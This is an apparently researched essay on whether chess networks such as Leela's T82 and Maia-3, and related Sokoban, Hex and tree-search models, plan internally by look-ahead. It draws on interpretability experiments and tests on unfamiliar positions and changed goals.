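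The steering experiment is somewhat encouraging on this point, though, because it intervenes at layer 13, after L12H12, and so changes the choice of move without affecting that step of the look-ahead. Look-ahead and move choice therefore seem at least partly separable, which a reusable search would require. But steering only made T82 play more boldly toward the same goal, and nobody has used it to make the network pursue a different one.

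## Which parts of the mechanism are specific to chess?

T82's look-ahead seems partly separable from its final choice of move, but it is unclear whether it is also separable from chess. If you removed everything in the network that concerns rooks, files and kings, a procedure for looking ahead might or might not remain. That depends on what the designers built into the network, what training added, and how tightly the two are mixed.

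| Part of the network | Supplied by | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Board turned to face the player to move | Designers | Two sides that play by the same rules |
| List of squares reachable from each square | Designers | How chess pieces move |
| Removal of illegal moves at the output | Designers | The full rules, for the present position only |
| Scores by source and target square | Designers | A move takes a piece from one square to another |
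| Attention table that changes with the position | Designers | Links between squares matter and can vary |
| Contents of that table | Training | How chess pieces move and get blocked |
| Heads that follow one piece's movement | Training | How that piece moves |

Only the reachable-squares list and the step that removes illegal moves contain rules of chess. That step doesn't help with look-ahead, because it applies only to the move T82 is about to play. If T82 represents a rook landing on h4 two moves later, the network itself has to compute whether a rook can get there.

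The list helps a little with that. Jenner and colleagues say it gives each square 64 ones and zeros that mark which squares some piece could reach from it in one move. For h4, that makes 25 squares on an empty board: 14 for a rook, 7 for a bishop and 4 for a knight. The list doesn't record which piece makes which move, so in the g6 puzzle the rook's starting square, d4, gets the same mark as g6, which is a knight's move from h4. Jenner and colleagues think the exact encoding probably matters little, since the network's first step can be trained to rearrange it in any way.

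Scoring moves by source and target square would suit many other board games. Shogi would need an addition for dropping captured pieces onto the board, and chess needs a small one for pawn promotion.

### A table of links between squares

In Leela's older convolutional networks, information about h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1. A transformer can link the two squares directly, but its standard design doesn't encode that h4 and h8 share a file. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024), a post by Leela's developers, reports that they first addressed this by giving each attention head a fixed table of learned numbers, one for each pair of squares, which made the network play as if it were 50% larger. They then let the table change with the position, using a component they called smolgen. This improved play by as much as another 50% increase in size would, and slowed the network by only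 10%.

With smolgen, the weight that square i gives to square j is

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of [q_i · k_j / √d + B_ij(s)]

The dot product compares lists of d numbers computed from the contents of the two squares. B is smolgen's table for the position s. To produce it, smolgen compresses each square to about 32 numbers, joins these lists, and compresses the result to about 256 numbers that summarise the whole board. From this summary, it computes a set of mixing weights w for each head and blends a stock of templates T, each a 64-by-64 table:

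B(s) = Σ w_k(s) T_k

Adding 3 to one square's score multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 20, so the table can let information pass between squares, or stop it when pawns block the centre.

Geometric Attention Bias, which Monroe and colleagues built into Chessformer, is essentially smolgen under a new name. They call it "currently specialized to chess", but its code contains no reference to rooks or diagonals. The designers supplied empty templates covering every pair of squares, and training filled them in. The same code could presumably learn the geometry of another game on 64 squares, but it would have to start from scratch.

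### How much strength comes from the table?

Two studies trained small networks that differed mainly in how they represented the location of squares. An absolute encoding gives each square its own learned numbers, and the network must learn how squares relate. A relative bias adds one learned number for each displacement, such as "one file right, two ranks up", so an attention head can give more weight to knight's moves anywhere on the board. The Shaw encoding learns separate numbers for every pair of squares, but these stay the same in every chess position.

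| Study | Position information | Matches the search's top move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and Chalmers | Absolute | 57.4% | – | – |
| | Relative bias | 58.2% | – | – |
| | Shaw encoding | 59.3% | – | – |
| Monroe and colleagues | Absolute | 56.6% | 0 | 61.0% |
| | Relative bias | 57.5% | +40 | 63.2% |
| | Geometric Attention Bias | 58.5% | +83 | 64.2% |
| | Geometric Attention Bias, smaller network | 57.0% | −4 | 61.5% |

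At the size Monroe and Chalmers used, doubling the network adds about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, slightly less than switching from the absolute to the Shaw encoding added. In the Chessformer comparison, about half of the 83 Elo came from representing displacements directly, and the other half from letting the table adapt to the position. The network with the adaptive table was also about 9% larger, which may account for a little of the gain.

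The smaller network in the last row matched the network with the absolute encoding, using about two-thirds of the parameters. The reduction was similar in Maia-3, a family of Chessformer networks that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict the moves of human players of a given rating. A 3-million-parameter network with the adaptive table was as accurate as a 4.6-million-parameter network without it.

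These are useful gains, but a network can play well without the table. The 270-million-parameter DeepMind network reads the board as a line of text and still reached 2299 Elo. In *ChessMimic*, Johnson (2026) trained 9-million-parameter networks that also read the board as text, with one learned vector for each place in the line. Their accuracy at predicting human moves was between those of the 5-million and 23-million-parameter Maia-3 networks. The comparison somewhat favors ChessMimic, because Johnson trained a separate network for each of 14 rating bands, while one Maia-3 network covers them all.

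So chess-shaped attention seems to make learning more efficient without being necessary for strong play. These ablations measured only strength and accuracy, so they don't show whether it is necessary for look-ahead. Someone could test this by training a copy of T82 without smolgen and repeating the patching experiments on it. If the 3rd move's square still mattered, look-ahead couldn't depend on smolgen.

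### What training added

The heads that follow one piece's movement came from training alone. Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in their largest network were of this kind, and that a head keeps its pattern even after its piece has left the board. They also found heads that always attend to the opponent's queen, or to squares of the same colour. Another type picks out the pieces that can move to a given square. It appeared in networks of different sizes, but always in the second half of the layers, so it probably depends on information about movement that earlier layers collect.

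This learned knowledge of the rules is imperfect. The Lc0 developers show a head in layer 10 of BT4 that links a black knight on d4 to f6, although no knight can make that move. They explain that the head separately checks whether the piece is a type that can reach f6 and whether it stands a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. The knight on d4 passed both checks because Black had another knight and a bishop that could reach f6, and d4 is a bishop's move from f6. A hand-written move generator would not make this mistake. Any look-ahead that relies on such heads will inherit their errors, probably most often in unusual positions.

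Attention in these networks divides fairly neatly into geometry and content. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3's attention scores across 30,000 positions. Between scores for the same square in different positions, the correlation was 0.77 for the geometric table and 0.23 for the part computed from the squares' contents. Between different squares in the same position, the correlations were 0.005 and 0.82. The table mostly encodes which squares a given square connects to in any position, and the content part directs nearly every square's attention to the same few important pieces. In one example, the table links a rook on c1 to the squares a rook's move away, the content part highlights the important pieces, and the sum singles out a pinned knight on c5.

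The content part also depends heavily on chess, because what matters in this case is a pinned knight. The principle of attending to what matters now sounds more general, since it would be useful in any game.

The features that Lin and colleagues extracted from BT4 also have chess labels, such as "opponent's knight", "bishop movement" and "check that wins a rook or queen". A broader feature in the last layer marks the landing square of BT4's preferred move. It is active on 78.7% of such squares, so it must cover several kinds of piece. This isn't surprising, because the last layer is close to an output that scores landing squares. The other labels may make the network look more chess-specific than it is, because a feature for knight moves is easier to recognise and test than one that means "this line fails".

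### Turning up the skill setting

If look-ahead were a general procedure that ran for more steps in harder positions, longer calculations might use deeper layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) reports relevant results from the 23-million-parameter Maia-3. Maia-3 takes a rating as part of its input, and changing that rating changes how well it plays without changing its weights.

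Litman started with forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, and used only those that attack the king and queen. For each of 500 positions per type of piece, he removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the fork's score changed. He repeated this at 19 skill settings from 700 to 2500, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

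Suppose one head in layer 2 has an effect of 2, and heads in layers 5 and 7 have effects of 1 each. The average depth is (4 + 5 + 7)/4 = 4. If the two deeper heads double their effects, the average rises to (4 + 10 + 14)/6, or about 4.7, although the head in layer 2 still has an effect of 2.

Something like this happened in Maia-3. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps from the lowest setting to the highest, for a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.52 for both rook and pawn forks. One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect for all four pieces. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as important for knight forks, and by the highest setting they accounted for 30% of the total effect. One of them, in layer 5, attends in the pattern of a knight's move.

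Moves that lose a piece became less likely as the skill setting rose, but their average depth still increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, so confidence alone doesn't explain the deepening.

Litman then turned to Lichess puzzles, and measured how much more the solution deepened than the network's best other move in the same position:

| Type of position | Extra deepening (layers) |
|---|---|
| Knight fork of king and queen | 0.51 |
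| Smothered mate (given by a knight) | 0.30 |
| Discovered attack | 0.28 |
| Mate in one | 0.15 |
| Mate in two | 0.10 |
| Mate in three | 0.12 |
| Very long solution without mate | 0.10 |
| Sacrifice | 0.01 |

Mates in three, which require five moves of calculation, differ from mates in one, which require a single move, by no more than the margin of error. Knight moves stand out much more. Litman concludes that the network organises its knowledge by type of piece, and that a puzzle's difficulty doesn't predict how far its solution moves.

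That fits the results, with two reservations. First, bishops, rooks and pawns are practically indistinguishable, so the evidence shows only that knights differ from everything else. Second, the measure is how much depth changes as the skill setting rises, so a mate in three could use deeper layers than a mate in one at every setting and still deepen by the same amount. The result is evidence against the idea that extra skill in Maia-3 consists of longer calculation, but it is weaker evidence about whether long calculations use more layers. Maia-3 was also trained to predict human moves, including mistakes, so its training may have favored learning look-ahead less than Leela's did.

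Even the knight's special treatment may be built from simpler features that would apply to any piece. In an earlier post, *Fork Around and Find Out Part 2* (2026), Litman found that the smallest Maia-3 builds its representation of a knight fork mostly by combining "gives check" with "attacks the queen".

### What would be left without the chess?

Without its chess terms, the account of T82 is roughly that the network represents a later step at the place where it happens, works out the consequences, passes the result to the place of an earlier step, and adjusts that step's score. Only working out the consequences has to involve chess, and in T82 the piece-movement heads seem to do much of this.

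The rest of the mechanism moves information from one square to another, which is unremarkable because every attention head in every transformer passes information between tokens. We need to explain how the head L12H12 picks h4, out of 64 squares, as the one whose information should go to g6. The probe that Jenner and colleagues modelled on this head works without smolgen's table, so the link seems to depend on what the network has computed about the two squares, and not just on their positions on the board. This is what we would expect if the step were fairly general.

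It would also be a mistake to count the chess-specific parts and conclude that the procedure must be chess-specific too. An ordinary search program has the same mixture. In its simplest form, it computes

V(s) = max over a of [−V(next(s, a))]

and replaces V with a scoring function h once it reaches its depth limit. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. All the chess is in h and in "next", which applies the rules. Those two parts could take up thousands of lines of code, and someone who inspected the program piece by piece would find chess nearly everywhere. Yet the line above would play draughts if you supplied the rules and a scoring function for draughts. Any search needs a model of its domain, so finding heads for rooks and knights in T82 is compatible with a general procedure.

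The answer depends on whether the general part stays the same when the chess part changes. In the search program it does, because the formula uses whatever "next" returns. There is some evidence that it also does in T82. The same probe, with the same weights, finds the 3rd move whether a rook or a knight makes it, so the network must represent future moves of different pieces in a similar format. Cruz's findings that different heads carry the information in different tactics are evidence against this.

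Knowledge can also be general to a limited degree. In the LessWrong discussion *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, one of the look-ahead paper's authors gives an example from the g6 puzzle. A network could learn that with the king on h8 the h7 pawn is "effectively pinned", so it doesn't really protect g6. That would help with a knight sacrifice on g6 and with captures there by other pieces.

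Researchers could test whether the look-ahead procedure is separable from the chess knowledge by changing how one piece moves. They would retrain T82 on games in which, for example, rooks can move at most three squares, updating only the rook heads. If the network then found combinations that depend on the new rook move, and L12H12 still carried the information back to the first move, the chess-specific part would be replaceable. If the network found them only after L12H12 was also retrained, the procedure would be much harder to separate from the chess knowledge.

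## Does the skill carry over to unfamiliar positions and changed goals?

Researchers and engine developers have tested how well a trained network plays when given positions unlike any it trained on, or a game with a different way of winning. These tests measure only the quality of the moves, so they can't show whether a network looks ahead, but they show how much of its skill remains when familiar patterns stop applying. They are simpler than changing how T82's rooks move and retraining only the rook heads, which nobody is known to have done.

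A failure can mean different things depending on whether the positions or the goal changed. A procedure that follows lines of play should still work when only the positions are unfamiliar, provided the network can evaluate the positions those lines reach. If the goal has changed, even a perfect search will fail unless something supplies the new goal.

### Three queens and fifteen knights

In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench to predict Stockfish's best move in a single pass. Before training, they removed about 2.5 million positions that only a pawn promotion could have produced, such as those with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. This let them use such positions as a test.

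This network isn't Leela, and there are no known patching or probing experiments on it. It may not look ahead even in ordinary positions.

Nothing stops the network from choosing an illegal move, so the team could measure legal play separately from good play:

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
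| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network usually plays legal moves even in unfamiliar positions. In the last row, White has up to 15 knights and four rooks against a lone king, and the network makes a legal move nine times out of ten. In the 1,000 puzzles with promoted pieces, it made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their own king. It avoided this mistake in the other 338 puzzles that contained a pin. So its knowledge of how pieces move doesn't depend on the usual number of them.

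The network is much worse at choosing good moves on the crowded boards. It did about as well as random legal choice, which in a position with 70 legal moves would match Stockfish's first choice 1.4% of the time and its top ten 14% of the time. White is winning so easily in these positions, though, that many moves are probably equally good.

The puzzles are the best evidence that tactical skill carries over. They usually have only one good move, so agreement with Stockfish is a fair measure. Agreement dropped from 70.5% on the ordinary puzzles to 67.7% on the unfamiliar ones, which is small enough to be chance with 1,000 puzzles in each set. The network also found the whole solution almost as often, in 54.7% of the unfamiliar puzzles compared with 58.8% of the ordinary ones.

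However, the extra piece that makes a position unfamiliar may be irrelevant to the solution. If a rook and queen give mate on one side of the board, a stored pattern for that mate still works with an extra queen on the other side. A harder test would use only puzzles whose solution depends on the extra piece.

Agreement is harder to interpret in the game positions with extra pieces. A player with three queens often has many ways to win, and choosing the second-best counts as a mistake. Measuring how far each move lowers the chance of winning would be more informative.

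### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, rearranges the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game, which makes memorised openings mostly useless. Castling works a little differently, but the pieces move as usual and the goal is still checkmate.

The network matched Stockfish's first choice in only 22.7% of the starting positions, partly because so many first moves are good. It chose one of Stockfish's top ten moves in 88.8%. At most 20 moves are legal, and Mészáros and colleagues estimate that about 12 are realistic, since neither the network nor Stockfish often moves a pawn just one square. A random choice among 12 moves would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time and its top ten 83% of the time. The network was therefore well above chance at matching the first choice, but only slightly above chance at choosing a top-ten move.

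The network's first move was to push the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 positions (72%). Stockfish chose one of those two moves in only 267 (28%) and spread its other choices over many pawns, presumably because the best pawn to move depends on which pieces stand behind it. Both moves are common first moves in standard chess, so the network seems to have kept playing standard openings even though the pieces started on different squares.

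Mészáros and colleagues also entered the network in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, and let it play on Lichess. (Horde is a variant in which White has only pawns.)

| Game | Place out of six | Tournament score | Lichess rating | Share of Lichess players rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 3rd | 61% | 1550 (bullet) | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | 5th | 36% | 1571 | 42.9% |
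| Horde | 6th | 15% | 1178 | 8.4% |

The network finished 115 points above the middle version of Stockfish in standard chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, a drop of about 240 points. In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for each side, so bad opening moves by the network can't explain the drop. The positions after those ten moves may still have been unusual.

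On Lichess, the network seems to play Chess960 almost as well as standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also depend on memorised openings and so get worse at Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches in the same way in both games. That could be part of the reason, but the opponents also differed. Their average rating was 2041 in Chess960 and 1572 in standard bullet (very fast games), and they were human in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the bullet games. The network scored 30% in Chess960, whereas a player rated 1571 should score about 6% against someone rated 2041. Either its opponents varied widely in strength or 100 games were too few to settle the rating, so the tournament is the better comparison.

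Ruoss and colleagues had earlier found a larger drop with their 9-million-parameter network, which evaluates each legal move once. Its Lichess rating against bots was 2054 in blitz but 1539 in Chess960, and they concluded that the change to Chess960 was too great for their models to handle.

These networks are also weak players. The one that Mészáros and colleagues trained has a Lichess rating of around 1550, compared with more than 2600 for T82, so it may lack abilities that T82 has.

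### What a search loses in the same test

Leela's record in Chess960 comes from games in which it used its external search. Its developers finished adding support for the variant in 2020, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020). In the April 2020 forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Pfannschmidt and others discussed a small network that the Leela team had trained on Chess960. One tester found it weak, but it had barely begun training.

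That November, Nay Lin Tun (2020), in *Leela doing well in chess 960 in TCEC!*, reported that Leela was the only unbeaten engine so far in the Chess960 event of a leading computer championship. Its network had apparently trained on few Chess960 positions, if any. A developer said the network still couldn't identify which of the opponent's rooks could castle. Another forum user pointed out that Leela had drawn all six games against Ethereal, an engine it normally outperformed by about 200 Elo. Leela's strength seems to have carried over only partly, even with a search program that applied the rules correctly.

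Stockfish has a similar weakness because its search relies on a small neural network to evaluate positions. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* describes a version trained partly on a form of Chess960 in which the two sides start with their pieces arranged differently. It won 2,215 of 10,000 test games and lost 1,042, and the developers attribute the gain to the new data.

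A network that gets worse at Chess960 may still contain search. It could follow lines correctly in an unfamiliar position and still misjudge the resulting positions. Stockfish searches, and it also played below its potential until its evaluation had learned from suitable positions.

### Leela without its bishops

In odds games, the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. Leela's developers have run bots that give odds to human players since 2023, so Leela has often played positions that standard games never reach.

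Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that regular Leela networks' play deteriorated quickly as the developers removed more pieces, even with a setting called Contempt, which makes Leela's search assume a weaker opponent. Missing bishops caused particular trouble. The network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weaknesses their absence left in the pawn structure.

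This looks like stored knowledge applied where it no longer holds. A bishop normally covers certain squares, so a player can safely make pawn moves that leave those squares without a pawn's protection. Without the bishop, the same moves are bad, but the network kept making them. Calculating from only the pieces on the board would avoid such errors when their consequences appear within a few moves. But pawn weaknesses matter over dozens of moves, so the failure concerns Leela's positional judgement more than its tactical look-ahead.

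At first, the developers used some networks that still played well enough in selected positions. They later fine-tuned networks on odds games. According to Lc0, one of these started each game a knight down against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14, drew two and lost two.

The networks can also handle odds that they didn't train on. In queen-for-knight odds, Leela starts without its queen and the human starts without a knight. The bot for these games uses a network trained for rook odds, but it scored over 86% in its first 300 blitz games against titled players, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on lichess* (2026).

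These results are good evidence that fine-tuning teaches something broader than how to play one set of starting positions. It might teach a general habit of avoiding exchanges and keeping the game complicated, which helps a stronger player with any handicap. Leela also used its search program in these games, so the results are only weak evidence about its network alone.

### Horde

Horde changes Black's goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing everything White has. Black has the usual pieces, and White still wins by checkmate.

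Ordinary Stockfish can't play this game, because its search looks for checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish instead, a version that supports chess variants. They write that their network won 76 of 250 games as Black, but their table of results gives 45, and 76 is its total for both colours. There were no draws, so the wins for each player were:

| Player | Wins as White, out of 250 | Wins as Black, out of 250 |
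|---|---|---|
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 4 | 208 | 231 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 3 | 167 | 211 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 2 | 100 | 156 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 1 | 77 | 141 |
| Fairy-Stockfish, level 0 | 40 | 93 |
| Transformer | 31 | 45 |

Mészáros and colleagues note that the network plays better as Black, with the new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. But every player did better as Black. The engines' odds of winning were 2.5 to 3.1 times higher with Black than with White, while the network's were only about 1.6 times higher. The network won so few games that its figure is uncertain, but these results give no sign that it adapted to Black's goal.

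A tendency to capture pieces could explain the network's 45 wins in Horde. Taking an undefended pawn is good in standard chess, and in Horde it also brings Black closer to winning. Stopping a pawn from promoting is useful in both games. Mészáros and colleagues write that the network "learns the strategy that capturing pieces is advantageous", but it had no training on Horde, so it must have learned that strategy from standard chess.

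A test for a real change of goal would need positions where the two games favour different moves. Suppose White has only two pawns left, one guarding the other, and Black's only quick win in Horde is to take the guarded pawn with the queen, let the other pawn recapture, and take that pawn with a rook. In standard chess, the same sequence gives up a queen for two pawns. A network that plays the queen capture here, but not in similar positions where it doesn't win, would be doing more than repeating the move preferences it learned from standard chess.

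### How would the network know the goal?

A deeper problem with using Horde as a test is that the network's input doesn't include the goal. It lists the pieces, whose turn it is and a few details such as castling rights. Nothing in it indicates that Black now wins by capturing everything, except perhaps the missing king, so even a network with an excellent internal search would keep searching for whatever it learned to search for.

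Ordinary Stockfish has a reusable search. With a new ending condition and evaluation, the same procedure can play Horde, as Fairy-Stockfish shows. But Stockfish would fail if the goal changed and the program didn't. A network's failures and occasional wins at Horde are therefore not evidence either way about whether it has a reusable search.

A fair test has to give the network the new goal. If the network represents its current goal in a specific place, researchers could find that place and change the goal there. They could also retrain the network briefly and see how quickly it adapts. Or they could train a network from the start to take the goal as an input, much as Maia-3 takes a player's rating, and then test whether it plans for a combination of goal and position that was missing from its training.

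### Hex with the winner and loser swapped

The closest published experiment uses Hex instead of chess. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Misère Hex has the same legal moves but the opposite goal, so the first player to connect their sides loses.

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained small convolutional networks on many board games with AlphaZero's method. They then tested each network, without retraining, on other versions of its game. In each test, the network played 300 games against one trained on that version, and each had trained for 20 hours. Both networks used tree search.

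The network trained on 11×11 Hex won every game on a 13×13 board. Its opponent was weaker because larger boards allow less training in the same time, but the skill clearly transferred. It won no games of Misère Hex, and neither did the networks trained on the four other board sizes. The network trained on Misère Hex also won no games of ordinary Hex.

The search program used the new rules and scored finished games correctly, but the networks guided it towards the old goal. Reversing the sign of the value output wouldn't have fully fixed this. That output predicts who will connect first when both players are trying to connect, as they do in Hex, but players in Misère Hex try to avoid connecting.

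Soemers and colleagues then gave the networks another 20 hours of training on Misère Hex. Their opponent was still a network that had trained only on Misère Hex, for 20 hours:

| First trained on | Wins at Misère Hex before retraining | Wins after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 Hex | 0% | 56.7% |
| 9×9 Hex | 0% | 93.7% |
| 11×11 Hex | 0% | 98.3% |
| 13×13 Hex | 0% | 57.3% |
| 19×19 Hex | 0% | 3.3% |

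The 11×11 network's recovery suggests that much of what it had learned was useful for both goals. Knowing which stones are connected, or soon could be, helps whether you want to make a connection or avoid one. But the network had trained for twice as long as its opponent, and a network trained on Misère Hex for all 40 hours would have been a better comparison. Retraining also took as long as the original training, so the network had plenty of time to learn new mechanisms. The 19×19 network's poor result shows that earlier training can even hinder later learning. Since all these networks played with an external search, the experiment tests whether their guidance can be reused, not whether they search internally.

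### New rules for chess

In chess, researchers have mostly trained new networks for new rules. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine variants, including one without castling and one where pawns can move sideways. This shows how much a standard chess network would have to relearn, but it doesn't test whether a network can reuse its skill.

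Piece values, for example, change with the rules. Tomašev and colleagues estimated them by predicting results from the number of pieces each side had. A knight was worth 3.05 pawns in standard chess, 2.25 when pawns could always advance two squares, and 1.8 when pawns could move sideways. A network that kept the standard-chess values would not trade a knight for two pawns in the sideways game, even though the trade is slightly favourable there. It could make this mistake even if its look-ahead worked perfectly.

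One of the nine variants changes the goal but not the legal moves. In standard chess, stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but isn't in check, is a draw. In this variant, the player who forces stalemate wins.

The change has little effect on the opening. To measure this, Tomašev and colleagues sampled opening lines from the standard network's policy p and compared their probabilities under another network's policy q:

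D = average of [log p(line) − log q(line)]

D was 2.59 for the stalemate variant and 24.23 for sideways pawns. This means the stalemate network gave a typical standard opening about one-thirteenth of the probability that the standard network gave it, while the sideways-pawn network gave it about one 30-billionth of that probability. Vladimir Kramnik, who worked on the study, judged that the stalemate rule mostly affects certain endgames.

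Rewarding stalemate would be a convenient test for Leela because nearly all of its chess knowledge would remain valid. Researchers could briefly retrain T82 on positions where one move forces stalemate, then test it on positions where stalemate takes three moves. If it sacrificed material to reach stalemate from that distance, despite being rewarded only for the one-move case, and patching the 3rd move's target square disrupted the choice, it would have used look-ahead for a new goal.

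Antichess would be a more drastic test. A player wins by losing every piece or being stalemated, captures are compulsory, and the king is an ordinary piece (Lichess, *Antichess*). A habit of winning material, which helps in Horde, would lose games here. *A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant* (Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues, 2024) describes an antichess engine that combines a neural network with tree search, but it was trained for that game. Nobody appears to have published a test of Leela's networks on antichess, with or without retraining.

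## Do networks trained on other tasks plan in the same way?

Some networks that were never trained on chess also represent later steps before choosing the first one. The best-studied examples are a network that pushes boxes around a grid and a small transformer that finds paths through trees. A Go network that judges a long forced sequence is a more doubtful case. These networks can be compared with T82 by whether the network receives its goal as an input, whether more computing time improves its plan, and whether the mechanism still works on larger or altered problems.

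### Drawing routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The network that researchers have studied most has about 1.3 million parameters and three layers. It runs those layers three times before every action and keeps its internal state from one action to the next. Unlike Leela, it had no search program to imitate. It learned by trial and error from rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a small penalty for each step.

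Bush and colleagues trained a probe to read the network's 32 numbers for one square and predict which way the network will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. Across the whole board, these predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar probe could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

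Bush and colleagues then changed the network's plan. They used 200 simple levels in which a box could take a short or a long route and the network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the box then took the long route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% when they added random vectors of similar size. Jenner had no comparable result for T82.

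On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues redirected a box in 49% of attempts. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success in any of them. The network seemed to resist changes that would get a box stuck.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its routes. Its internal state consists of channels, each a grid with one number per square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. The routes develop as follows:

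1. High numbers appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If "box right" is active on one square, for example, it becomes active on the next square to the right, where the box would land.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same weights spread back along a blocked route, erasing it.
4. If two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

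The third step is a form of backtracking. In one level, a route ran into a wall and faded, and another replaced it. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the route continued straight through the wall. They made the same change in cases from 512 levels. In channels for distant moves, it kept the route from fading in 85% of cases, compared with 49% in channels for nearer moves.

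Researchers disagree about whether to call this search. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, because the team couldn't find a value for each plan. The 2025 study found rival routes side by side, with one suppressing the other. I would call that internal search, though the network compares the routes crudely. In one test, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of completion, and it picked the longer one. It normally picks short routes only because they connect sooner.

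The 2025 study also presents the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that runs its own search to meet an objective. Whether it qualifies depends on how strictly you read the definition's phrase "explicitly represented objective". The network does steer its routes toward targets, but the researchers found nothing in it that scores a whole plan against the reward.

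### More time and bigger warehouses

The Sokoban network receives the target positions as input, and the same weights can produce routes to any of them. But the goal of getting boxes onto targets is fixed, and the network has no input that would change it to keeping boxes off them.

Giving the network extra computing time, by making it wait six steps at the start of a level, raises the share of levels it solves by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues found that its plan becomes more accurate as it waits. The network also gets extra time by walking in circles before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles its plan grows by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at similar times in other levels. Forcing it to wait six steps first eliminated about 75% of the early circles.

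The mechanism also works on some larger levels. The network's output layer fits only the 10×10 grids it trained on, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action from the internal state. With no further training, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were more than 10 squares wide and more than 10 squares tall, compared with 221 of 486 that fit within the original grid. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the original area and number of boxes.

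On a simple zigzag level, the network succeeded up to 15×15 and failed from 16×16 onwards, however long it waited. The later study found that the numbers marking a route get weaker as the route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain these numbers by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25, though larger factors made its plans unstable. The researchers used their explanation to repair a failure, which is good evidence that they understood the mechanism.

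The network also changed suddenly during training, in the way p.b. expected of Leela if it had learned to search. The weights that make rival directions suppress each other appeared between 10 and 19 million steps into a 2-billion-step run. Researchers could look for a similar change in Leela by tracking L12H12, the head that links T82's 3rd move to its 1st, across copies of the network saved during training.

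### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, studied a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Its input lists the links of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal node and the root, and it has to write out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path in 99.7% of new ones.

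It does this by working backwards. Suppose the path starts at node 3, the goal is node 12, and the tree contains the links 3→7 and 7→12. The first layer joins the two ends of each link and copies the goal to the position where the next node will be predicted. The second layer finds the link that ends at 12 and adds its other end, 7. The third layer finds the link that ends at 7 and adds 3, the start of the path, so the next node must be 7.

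Each layer after the first can climb one level, so the transformer can work back five steps in a single pass. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the transformer performed nearly as well as before.

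For longer paths, it runs the same climb from several other nodes in parallel, stores the results at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. Patching those positions had almost no effect for paths of up to five steps but a large effect for longer ones. The last two layers also use a heuristic that favours child nodes that have children, which helps when the climb doesn't reach far enough.

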